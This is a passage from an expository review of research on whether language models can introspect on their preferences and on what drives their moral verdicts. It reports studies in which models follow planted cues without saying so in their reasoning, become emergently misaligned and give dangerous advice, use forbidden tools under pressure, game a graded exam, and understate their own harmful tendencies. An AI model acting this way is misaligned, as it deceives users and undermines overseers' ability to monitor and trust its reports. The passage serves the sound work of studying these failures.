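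A probe that predicts a model's verdict early doesn't prove that the model has already decided. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe may detect an answer the model is merely about to mention. In moral dilemmas, a probe could also succeed by detecting the facts of the case. If a model nearly always saves five people over one, a probe that detects the numbers will predict its verdicts well even if the model has not yet compared the options.

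Another approach is to compare chains of thought that end in opposite answers. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, asked eight models factual questions and showed them a document containing a wrong answer. In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's answer under one set of instructions and rejected it under another. Its two chains of thought had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs that reached the same answer and 0.140 for pairs about unrelated questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice described Tsutomu Seki as a Japanese astronomer who discovered a comet and taught guitar. It then allowed in one response that someone of that name might be a politician, but rejected the idea in the other.

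This doesn't show that the answer came first. The similarity score depends heavily on subject matter, so two chains that list the same facts will score highly even if they differ at the step that decides the answer. The same problem could arise with moral verdicts, although this study did not test them. A model might mention the number of lives at stake and the duty not to cause harm whichever way it decides, so a reader would learn which factors it considered but not which one decided the verdict.

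### Does the reasoning mention a planted cue?

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a question, then repeat it with an added cue that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours that answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the switch. The researchers then count how often the model's written reasoning mentions the cue in such cases.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023, and Yanda Chen and colleagues applied it in 2025 to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises both studies as finding that models frequently follow a hint without mentioning it. A later study of twelve reasoning models, which Jeripity Venkata cites, found that models acknowledged the cue in their chain of thought 87.5% of the time, but in their response only 28.6% of the time.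 A user who reads only the response may therefore miss an influence that the model acknowledged in its chain of thought.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The cue was a user preference on one of five subjects, including ethics, where the user leaned either utilitarian or deontological. Some prompts stated the preference outright, while others left the model to infer it from material such as emails or notes. The cue came either in the user's message or from a tool.

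The researchers used a stricter standard than most earlier hint tests. The reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, and just mentioning it was not enough. All 15 models met this standard more often when the preference was stated than when they had to infer it, and more often when it came from the user's message than from a tool. This second difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, although the cue was worded identically in both places.

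How much tailoring goes unrecorded also depends on how often models follow the preference:

unrecorded tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records it).

If half of a model's answers follow the preference and its reasoning records this in 60% of them, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference without the reasoning recording it. When the preference came from a tool, the OLMo models rarely recorded that they were following it, but they also rarely followed it, so unrecorded tailoring was rare.

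Depending on the kind of cue, 43% to 58% of answers followed the preference. Each question had two sides, and the researchers counted only cases in which the model had not committed to a side without the cue. Some answers may still have matched the preference by coincidence, in which case the model had no influence to report in its reasoning. The main results also combine all five subjects, so they don't show how often models report such influences on ethical questions.

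Instructions did not reliably solve the problem. When Gema and colleagues told the models to say where each piece of information came from and how it shaped the answer, the gap between user messages and tools narrowed in seven models. In four of the seven, this was mainly because the models more often tailored their answers to the user's message without recording it.

Comparable results for the leading proprietary models are harder to find. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind does not systematically include such tests in its safety framework reports.

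Faithful chains of thought may be especially hard to get for moral verdicts. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task, and Madur's results suggest that models can give most moral verdicts without written reasoning. Many influences on a moral judgment are also harder to report than a hint, because the model can reread a hint in the prompt, while a preference that came from training may appear nowhere in the conversation.

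## Can a model report preferences that fine-tuning is known to have given it?

Researchers who check a model's explanation of a moral judgment usually have to work out the judgment's cause themselves. Nobody knows for certain why GPT-5.2 sent the car into the barrier, so they change the dilemma, collect new verdicts and infer a cause. If that cause differs from the one the model gave, the mistake may be in their inference rather than in the model's explanation.

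Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a particular preference, so that they know in advance what an accurate self-report would be. For example, they can train a model to give more weight to noise than price when choosing a washing machine, then ask it what it looks for in one.

The right answer is informative only if the model had no easier way to get it. It might have read the answer in its training data, guessed it from common sense, or worked it out from choices it could see in the conversation. Five rules close off these routes:

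1. Install the preference through example choices alone. Each example consists of a case and the option to pick.
2. Never state the preference in the training data, and leave out any description of the model's character.
3. Pick the preference at random, so that nobody could guess it from what people or AI systems usually prefer.
4. Confirm on new cases that the preference took hold, and compare the self-report with what the model learned, which may differ from what the researchers meant to teach it.
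5. Ask for the report in a new conversation, where the model can't see any of its choices.

Self-descriptions in the fine-tuning data would give away the answer, and they can also change the model's behaviour. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on questionnaires that psychologists use to measure traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. Training on as few as 36 questionnaire items changed the models' behaviour on other tests, including their choices in moral dilemmas. A model trained this way might describe its character accurately just by repeating its training data.

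### Tendencies learned from examples

Jan Betley and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to teach models broad tendencies. In one experiment, they trained models to take risks, for example by choosing a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller, certain one. The training examples did not label either option as risky. In an example that Lindsey quotes, the researchers later asked a model about its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries, and it answered "Risk-seeking". They also trained models to write insecure code, and to play a game in which the model tries to get a user to say a particular word without using the word itself or letting the user guess the aim.

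Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the three experiments on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They left the original models unchanged and trained small sets of added weights, called adapters. Gemma 2 9B, trained on risky choices, described itself correctly in every response. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trained on insecure code, did so in 82% to 85% of responses. In the word game, Gemma 2 27B gave answers fitting its secret word 56% to 72% of the time, depending on the word and adapter size.

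In one question, the researchers told the model that they had fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a certain way, and asked it to guess which way. Because the question already attributes the tendency to fine-tuning, a correct answer shows that the model can identify a preference it has, but not that it can tell the preference came from training.

It is less clear what the model has to know about itself to answer correctly. Lindsey argues that the risk result requires privileged access. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler explanation in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They trained Gemma 3 12B to choose consistently risky or consistently safe options, and found that the training did little more than add one fixed pattern to the model's activations. Adding such a pattern directly, without any other training, produced both the choices and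 the matching self-description. The ten words that the pattern for safe choices boosted most included "cautious", "cautions" and words for lowering or reducing in several languages.

The training may therefore have pushed the model towards the general idea of caution, which could affect both which lottery it picks and which word it gives when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. Lindsey cites the same finding as evidence of an introspective mechanism, because the change inside the model caused the report. But such a change can cause a report without the model representing anything about itself, and this simpler explanation seems sufficient for one-word answers about a single broad tendency.

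Wang and colleagues also trained the model to take risks only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The model learned this almost perfectly, but it did worse than before the training on questions about whether its behaviour depended on a trigger, whereas Betley's models had done better. This failure matters for morality because many moral preferences are conditional. For example, a person may be willing to lie to protect a friend but not to make money, and "I sometimes lie" would describe that preference poorly.

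### A hundred characters with random preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked for much more detailed reports, which a general push towards one idea could not easily produce. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose on behalf of 100 characters, each shopping for something different. Jason Bourne, for example, was choosing a central vacuum system, and his options differed in suction power, noise, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration.

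Each character's options differed on five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. A negative weight meant that the character wanted less of that attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. An option's score was the weighted sum of its attributes, as in Morris's study of homes, with each attribute rescaled so that feet and decibels were comparable. The character always chose the option with the higher score. The researchers fine-tuned both models on 50 of these choices per character, 5,000 in all. The training data included the options and the character's choice, but never the weights.

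To find out what the models had learned, Plunkett and colleagues had them make 50 new choices for each character, each in a separate conversation. They then fitted a logistic regression, as Freedman and Toni did for choices of drugs and policies, to find the five weights that best account for each character's choices. They compared the self-reports with these "learned weights" instead of with the random weights they had started from.

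For the self-reports, they showed each model ten new pairs of options per character, again in separate conversations. This time the model was not to give its choice. It had to state how heavily it had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100, and the researchers averaged the ten answers. They also put these questions to the original models, which had not had the training. The correlations were as follows:

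| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights with the random weights behind the training examples | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights with learned weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Untrained model's reported weights with the trained model's learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The bottom row tests whether common sense could explain the models' reports. An untrained model knows what most people want in a condo, but that knowledge barely helped here. GPT-4o's 0.10 is slightly above zero, perhaps because fine-tuning did not completely replace the preferences it already had. The trained models did far better, so fine-tuning must have given them some information about the weights that they could report as numbers.

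The reports were still rough. If both sets of weights followed bell curves centred on zero, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that the model got the direction of a preference right only about two times in three. Morris's participants averaged 0.80 and 0.86 when they reported what mattered to them in a home. However, 50 choices give only an approximate estimate of five weights, and errors in the estimates lower the correlation, so the models' reports may have been somewhat more accurate than these correlations indicate. Further training on correct reports raised the models' correlations. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, have since found accurate reports of this kind in a large open model.

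### What the models may have been doing

Singh and colleagues are sceptical of most evidence for introspection in models, but they call this experiment "the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature". They agree that it rules out guessing from common sense and rereading earlier choices. However, they point out that while learning to choose for Macbeth, a model might have stored a separate fact, such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", and later retrieved it. Plunkett and colleagues also accept that the training may, as a side effect, have taught the model to report the weights without introspecting.

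On that account, fine-tuning causes both the choices and the report, but neither causes the other. The report would be accurate but ungrounded, and it would become false if later training changed Macbeth's ceiling preference but not the stored fact. Researchers could check for this by retraining only the choices and asking the model again, although the new training might also update the stored fact.

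The model may also have been rationalising a single choice in each report, because the prompts showed it two options each time it reported its weights. It could have worked out which vacuum cleaner it would pick, without writing this down, and then claimed to value whatever that vacuum cleaner had more of. The average of ten such reports, based on ten different pairs, would still tend towards the real weights, because options that score well on heavily weighted attributes win more often. Comparing the ten reports before averaging them would help to test this, since the numbers should change with the options if the model rationalises, but stay much the same if it retrieves stored weights.

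Whether the models had privileged access depends on which observer they are compared with. They did better than an observer who saw only the question, which is all the untrained models saw. But Singh and colleagues note that anyone who can collect the model's choices can estimate the weights, which is how the researchers measured them. With 50 choices per character, the regression gave estimates that correlated at 0.84 or more with the random weights used for training. An outsider with the same choices would almost certainly have described the preferences better than the models did. In Morris's study, participants did better than observers who had seen all their choices, though those observers were people rather than a regression.

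The use of characters also makes it unclear whose preferences the models reported. Knowing that Macbeth wants low ceilings may be more like knowing a fact about a fictional person than knowing one's own mind. The researchers have since run similar experiments in which the model makes its own choices rather than a character's, and they report similar results.

All these reports describe standing preferences, and Freedman and Toni's equation shows that the attribute with the greatest weight need not decide a particular choice.

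### How a high correlation can hide a wrong answer

The same method could apply to moral preferences. Suppose researchers trained a model on dilemmas in which a driverless car can spare only one of two groups, then recovered its weights and asked it to report them. The numbers below are invented:

| A positive weight favours an option that | Learned weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| saves more lives | 80 | 60 |
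| saves older people | −40 | −10 |
| saves people who are breaking the law | 10 | 30 |
| saves relatives of the car's owner | 60 | 50 |
| leaves the car on its course | −20 | 10 |

To calculate the correlation, take the learned weights l and the reported weights m, and subtract from each the average of its column (18 and 28). Then

r = Σ(l − 18)(m − 28) / √[Σ(l − 18)² × Σ(m − 28)²] = 5,780 / √(10,480 × 3,280) ≈ 0.99.

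That is almost a perfect score, but the model reports a slight preference for leaving the car on its course when it slightly prefers steering. If two groups were alike in every other respect, the reported weights would predict the wrong verdict every time. Models also make claims about this preference when describing themselves. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both cited a reluctance to steer into people.

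Reported weights with the right signs can also mislead. Suppose the car must swerve in either case, and can save either elderly people crossing illegally or the same number of young people crossing legally. If the groups differ as much as possible in age and lawfulness, the learned weights give the elderly group −40 + 10 = −30 relative to the young group, so the model saves the young people. The reported weights give −10 + 30 = 20, which wrongly predicts that it will save the elderly people.

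Correlation misses these errors because it measures only whether the two columns rise and fall together. Multiplying every reported weight by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves it unchanged. Halving the learned weights in the example and adding 20 gives 60, 0, 25, 50 and 10, which is very close to what the model reported. Adding 20 also makes a small negative weight positive.

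Plunkett and colleagues had a good reason to use correlation: logistic regression produces weights on its own scale, so comparing them directly with numbers from −100 to 100 would make little sense. They also calculated each correlation across all 500 weights, so an upward shift for one character alone would have lowered it. But zero means "no influence" on both scales, so researchers can still count how often the signs agree. They can also test how well the reported weights predict new choices, much as Mayne and colleagues did with written explanations. Both checks seem essential for moral preferences, because a user who wants to know whether a model favours the young over the old cares about the direction of the preference before its exact size.

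### Models that rate themselves as harmful

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code or wrong answers to trivia questions can make it encourage violence or give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) investigated whether such models can report that they have become harmful.

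They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then tried to reverse the effect by fine-tuning the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they gave the model 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses and scored the worst of ten responses to each. They also asked the model in four ways whether it was harmless or harmful. One way was to have it answer an unrelated question in one language if it was harmless and in another if it was harmful. The table gives averages over the three sizes, on scales from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Before any of this training, the models behaved almost harmlessly and rated themselves close to 0.

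| Most recent training | Harmful behaviour | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Correct trivia answers, to reverse the effect | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Secure code, to reverse the effect | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 versions of the models, behaviour and self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79. The conversation contained no information about how the models had behaved, and the ratings fell again after the corrective training. Harm to others is a moral matter, so these self-ratings are closer to moral self-knowledge than reports about condos are.

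Vaugrante and colleagues caution that the training may have taught the models to describe themselves as misaligned, without any introspective reasoning. Villains in fiction often announce that they are villains. If bad examples push a model towards playing such a character, the model may adopt the character's way of talking about itself as well as its conduct. The researchers reply that the self-ratings track independent measures of behaviour and reverse when the behaviour does. But the reversal fits the role-playing explanation equally well, because training a model out of the villain's role would also remove the self-description that came with it.

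The trivia results have another weakness. Those models had learned to answer questions incorrectly, so one that still assessed itself as harmless could answer "harmful" just because it now gave wrong answers. Corrective training on right answers would then stop it from answering "harmful". The models trained on insecure code are therefore better evidence, though they rated themselves as much less harmful than the trivia models did.

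The self-ratings were also too favourable after the corrective training on trivia. Self-rated harmfulness fell by more than three-quarters, while harmful behaviour fell by only about two-fifths, though the two scales are not strictly comparable because the behaviour score counts only the worst responses. The full-sized model had almost recovered, with a harmfulness score of 0.18, but the two smaller ones had not, so anyone who relied on their self-ratings to check whether the training had worked would have been falsely reassured.

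In the study, models also completed a moral values questionnaire, rating how well statements about care, loyalty, authority and similar concerns described their opinions. The researchers compared the results with the models' direct ratings of their own values. The two measures usually changed in the same direction in the trivia models, but sometimes in opposite directions in the code models. Both measures are self-descriptions, and neither shows how a model would judge a case in which loyalty conflicts with care, so agreement between them would be evidence of consistency, not accuracy.

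### Would it work for moral preferences?

Nobody appears to have published the full experiment for morality, in which researchers would install random moral preferences through examples, confirm them on new dilemmas and ask the model to report them. Several studies have done part of it. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the responses it produces, to make models utilitarian or deontological. On new cases, the utilitarian model's score for agreement with its theory rose by 0.757, reaching 0.964, and the deontological model's rose by 0.450, reaching 0.657. These scores confirm that the models acquired the preferences, but they measure decisions, not self-knowledge. The method also trains the models' reasoning, so they may have practised stating the theory they were learning.

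*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) also looked at models' choices rather than their reports. It fine-tuned GPT-4o into a "rational" and a "moral" agent and tested both on dilemmas about driverless cars. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) comes closer to asking for a report. It fine-tuned models towards particular ethical theories and then measured how often they agreed with statements typical of each theory. But the training data may have stated the theories, and agreement is a weak form of self-report. Twelve of the thirteen models agreed with at least 72% of the statements typical of virtue ethics, so a model's agreement with such statements is little evidence that it holds that theory in particular.

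Whether models can accurately report installed moral preferences is therefore untested. The results for condos and refrigerators give some reason for optimism, since fine-tuning on dilemmas would work in the same way. But models already have strong moral preferences from earlier training, and fine-tuning might fail to instill a random weight that favors saving fewer lives. If it succeeded, it might also make the model harmful in general, as fine-tuning on insecure code can. The model could then describe itself as callous without being able to report the particular weight.

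Models also have stock answers about their values, but not about hose reach. A model that has learned to say that every life counts equally may keep saying so after researchers train it to favour the young. If so, its reports should be least accurate for the preferences that would be most embarrassing to admit, which are the ones users and developers most need to know about.

Researchers could test this directly by training many copies of one model, each to apply its own random weights to the five moral attributes in the example above. Using separate copies instead of characters would make the preferences the model's own. They would train a second set of copies on condos with the same weights, so that a copy that gave 60 to kinship would have a counterpart that gave 60 to ceiling height. They would compare only pairs in which both copies had learned their weights equally well. If the condo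 copies reported their weights accurately and their moral counterparts did not, the subject of the choice would explain the difference. The researchers could then check whether the moral reports had drifted towards what the model said about its values before training.

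## Is a correct self-report about this model or about AI assistants in general?

A model can describe itself correctly without knowing anything that sets it apart from other models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models, three of them with reasoning both on and off, how often they would use a forbidden tool to finish a job under pressure. All twelve versions answered, in effect, "never". GPT-5.5 did not use the tool in any of the situations used for scoring, but nine of the other versions did, about 42% of the time on average. GPT-5.5's answer was correct, but it was no evidence about GPT-5.5 in particular because every version gave the same answer.

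Nisbett and Wilson argued that people's correct reports about themselves could come from common beliefs rather than self-knowledge. A model's correct self-reports could similarly come from what its training data says about how AI assistants behave. Researchers can check for this by asking the model about assistants in general, or by asking other models about themselves, and seeing whether those answers predict the model's behaviour as well as its self-reports do.

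### Forecasting how often a model will do something

Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations, most of which test morally relevant behavior, such as whether a model lies under pressure, breaks an airline's rules for an insistent customer, or treats demographic groups differently in loan and parole decisions. None of them has the model judge a moral dilemma, so applying the results to moral judgment requires an inference.

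Each evaluation covers several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an academic subject, and the model's rate is how often it abandons a correct answer when the user insists on another. The model predicts its rate in each condition, and the researchers correlate the predictions with the measured rates. The score depends on whether the model orders the conditions correctly, so a model that predicts the same rate for all of them scores zero.

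| Source of the predictions | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI assistants in general, from a similar description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, shown its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown the same rates | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
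| The model, about capable AI agents in general, shown the exact items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, with the exact items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. With the exact items shown, asking about AI agents in general worked as well as asking about the model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference includes an advantage of at most 0.03 for asking about the model.

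The 0.35 for other models' answers makes self-prediction look worse than it is, because averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison pairs each model's answers with one model's behaviour at a time. The answers then correlated 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. In the data Blandfort and Pawar used to develop their methods, this small advantage was concentrated in the evaluations of forbidden tools and factual knowledge. It disappeared from both in the data they held back for a final test.

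Answers about AI agents in general did not fit the model's own behaviour clearly better than other models' behaviour. They should have if the model had used self-knowledge to answer the general question, by working out what it would do itself and reporting that. Blandfort and Pawar also rewrote the surrounding instructions to remove the word "you". When the model could see the exact items, the correlation was 0.37 if the final question was about the model and 0.38 if it was about assistants in general.

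On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, self-reports from the larger models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) scored only 0.02 higher than those from smaller models. That difference could easily be chance, but the interval around it is wide, so a modest improvement remains possible.

### When a low score is informative

A low correlation might just reflect poor measurements. Each rate comes from a limited number of trials, such as 20 questions per academic subject. If a model's true rates of giving way are 30% in law and 35% in chemistry, chance could easily reverse their order in the data, making even a perfect forecaster look wrong. Blandfort and Pawar therefore simulated repeated measurements to estimate the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could expect, which they call the noise ceiling. They left out any combination of model and evaluation with a ceiling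 below about 0.71. In the rest, self-predictions made with the exact items typically reached 27% of the ceiling, so noise does not explain the low scores.

They also left out combinations in which a model never misbehaved, because there were no differences between conditions to predict. GPT-5.5's accurate "never" came from one of these. Leaving them out is reasonable in a test of whether models can tell risky situations from safe ones, but it means models get no credit for correctly denying that they have a tendency at all.

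Even with perfect measurements, a test can't detect self-knowledge if all the models behave alike. Nearly every assistant would save five people rather than one, so a model that says it would do so could be relying on self-knowledge or on general knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behaviour is its own with the formula

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.8 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.21, so about a fifth of the variation that can be predicted at all is specific to the model. The share was about 0.04 for factual knowledge, because models find the same subjects hard, and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules.

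The airline evaluation is a weaker test of self-knowledge than it might seem, because it had only seven scored conditions and the models saw only the opening of a long conversation. Even if they knew their own tendencies, they may have failed to foresee how the conversation would go. The evaluation of demographic bias is more informative, because its model-specific share was 0.76 and the models saw everything they would be responding to. Even so, their predictions scored 0.26 whether the question was about themselves or about AI agents in general.

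These answers may still contain a little self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar statistically removed whatever the other models' behaviour could predict, self-predictions made with the exact items still correlated at 0.15 with demographic bias and 0.21 with sycophancy. Some of this correlation could come from reading the items well, which would help in predicting any model.

General knowledge about AI assistants doesn't help rank models against one another, because it leads every model to the same answer. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about habits typical of AI assistants, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. People then rated samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between self-reports and ratings was 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable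 from zero. Models reported their wordiness somewhat more accurately, with a correlation of 0.40.

### The flattering first person

Naming the model in the question changed the answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they saw only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

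A lower estimate can be more accurate. When models saw the exact items from the test of lying under pressure, they overestimated their own rate of lying by 15 points and that of AI agents in general by 28. But models more often underestimated their own harmful behaviour, and the wording of the description could increase the underestimate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would game a graded exam 75% of the time, but its prediction fell to zero when the description spelled out that this meant picking wrong answers for points.

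Part of the explanation seems to be that "would you" prompts models to state a policy. Models asked about themselves often answered exactly 0, as a person might say "I would never do that", whereas models asked about assistants in general were more likely to estimate a frequency. Embarrassment, or something that functions like it, is probably not the full explanation. Blandfort and Pawar also tried a survey technique in which a model gives only the number of actions on a list that it would take, without identifying which ones, but the predictions were no better.

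Questions about a model's own values probably have the same problem, especially when the preference sounds bad, such as favouring women over men in life-and-death dilemmas. The bias may be weaker when both answers are respectable, such as whether the model cares more about duties or consequences. Asking how a typical assistant would treat men and women might produce a less flattering estimate, but it would not identify a model that differs from the rest.

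### Predicting the answer to a single prompt

An earlier study, *Looking Inward* by Binder and colleagues, found that models can report some facts about themselves that other models can't easily learn. The researchers asked models about properties of the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of their answer if someone asked them to continue a list of animals. Some questions concerned what the researchers call "ethical stance", for example whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

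The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one model being better at prediction in general.

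The predictions also followed changes in behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it responded to other prompts. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, although the new training included no questions about the model. The researchers suggest that the model simulates its answer and then identifies the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why it failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review. Singh and colleagues accept that simulation would be a kind of privileged access, but not that it would involve the model representing its own states.

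The advantage did not extend to sycophancy. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change an answer under pressure, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5%. Assistants commonly give in to users, so another model can anticipate it. General knowledge of assistants hardly helps to predict an arbitrary choice, such as the next animal in a list.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, suggest that this advantage may instead arise because similar models predict each other better, and a model is more similar to itself than to any other model. To separate similarity from self-knowledge, they tested 21 open models, including near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They measured how much more probability each model assigned to one sentence than to another, then asked it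 which was grammatical. If models can consult their own probabilities, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than its near-twin's. The answers did not match better, and a second experiment on predicting words gave the same result.

This is a strong objection to reading the result in *Looking Inward* as self-knowledge, since Llama and GPT-4o are quite different models. But the two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the 21 models had not been trained to predict their own behavior. Before such training, GPT-4o was right only 32.6% of the time, slightly better than always giving the most common answer.

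A later experiment suggests that training helps closely related models describe a model as much as it helps the model describe itself. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100, compared with 70.3 for a Qwen model of the same size. But the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.1, so these related models shared its advantage over Qwen.

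### Training on a model's own record

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach models about their own tendencies. They used a questionnaire in which "yes" affirms a behaviour in some questions and denies it in others. For each kind of behaviour, they calculated how much more often a model affirmed it when that meant saying "yes". This gap varies widely between models, so general knowledge is little help in predicting it. Training on their own answers made all four models better at predicting the gap for new kinds of behaviour.

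However, the training also changed the behaviour the models were predicting. Qwen2.5-72B's new predictions correlated 0.95 with its behaviour before training and 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards, so it had partly learned to describe its earlier behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama 3.3 70B, whose behaviour changed most, but their table appears to show the reverse for that model, with correlations of 0.74 for the old behaviour and 0.93 for the new. Researchers who train a model to report how it weighs men's and women's lives would have to measure its verdicts again afterwards, since the training could alter them.

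They then repeated the training from *Looking Inward* on four models. Llama 3.3 70B became much better at predicting its response to a single prompt, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 73.6%. But the correlation for its reports of how often it does things barely rose, from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models showed a similar pattern, so good predictions of single answers are not evidence that a model knows its general tendencies.

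### Why the studies disagree

A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers ask and whom they compare the model with:

| What the model had to do | Outside comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
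| Predict its answer to one prompt, after practice | A different model with similar practice | Clear self-advantage, but none for sycophancy |
| Explain a choice it had already made | Explanations from other families of models | Self-advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points |
| Report a preference from recent fine-tuning | The same model before that training | Correlations of 0.54 and 0.10 |
| Forecast how often it does something | The same question about AI agents in general | No self-advantage |
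| Judge sentences as its own probabilities would | Near-twins of the model | No self-advantage |

The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, shown in the second row, might have disappeared if the comparison had been with a nearly identical model. Lindsey interprets such results as showing that a model can draw on its own learned concepts, which no other model shares exactly, without being aware of its own processing. A model's reports about itself would then be somewhat more accurate than an unrelated model's reports about it, but perhaps no more accurate than a closely related model's.

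In the third row, from Plunkett's study, the untrained model did far worse even though it is nearly identical to the trained one. However, it had not been trained on the examples that taught the preference.

Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that accurate self-report also depends on whether the relevant information is present in a single pass through the network. When a model processes a prompt, its activations carry information about the answer it is going to give, and training can teach it to report that information. The rate at which it gives way to users or saves women exists only across many cases, so no single pass contains it. The hypothesis doesn't explain why the models showed no clear self-advantage in the version of the test with exact items, where they made a separate prediction for each item and should have been able to use information about that one answer.

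Models' advantage in reporting on themselves was clearest for arbitrary facts, such as the second letter of an answer or a randomly chosen preference, which can't be inferred from general knowledge of AI assistants. Moral preferences are probably partly predictable from such knowledge. Training gives many assistants similar values, but models have also differed over whether to favour men or women. A fair test of moral self-knowledge would concentrate on the preferences that vary most between models.

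A test of self-reports should also use a sensible standard for outside methods. In their paper on sampling temperature, Song and colleagues require a self-report to beat any outside method that takes the same amount of computation. Direct self-reports about rates fail this test, since asking about assistants in general takes about as much computation and predicted behaviour better. Song and colleagues cite *Looking Inward* as evidence of privileged access, but it is doubtful that its results meet their definition. Anyone can find the second character of Llama's answer by running Llama on the prompt, which takes no more computation than asking it to predict the character.

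Someone who wants to know a model's verdict on a single moral dilemma, such as whether to swerve, can likewise give it the dilemma. Asking the model would save a lot of work if it could say how it tends to judge across hundreds of dilemmas, but Blandfort and Pawar found almost no self-knowledge in forecasts of that kind.

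## Can models be trained to report what training changed in them?

Training a model to report some of its preferences correctly can make its reports of others more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues took the GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini models that had learned to shop for 100 characters and trained each one further on one example for each of 50 characters. The prompt asked how heavily the model was weighting each attribute, and the response gave the five random weights behind that character's choices. They then asked about the other 50 characters, whose weights had never appeared in any training data. They repeated this with the halves swapped and averaged the results. The correlation between reported and learned weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o mini.

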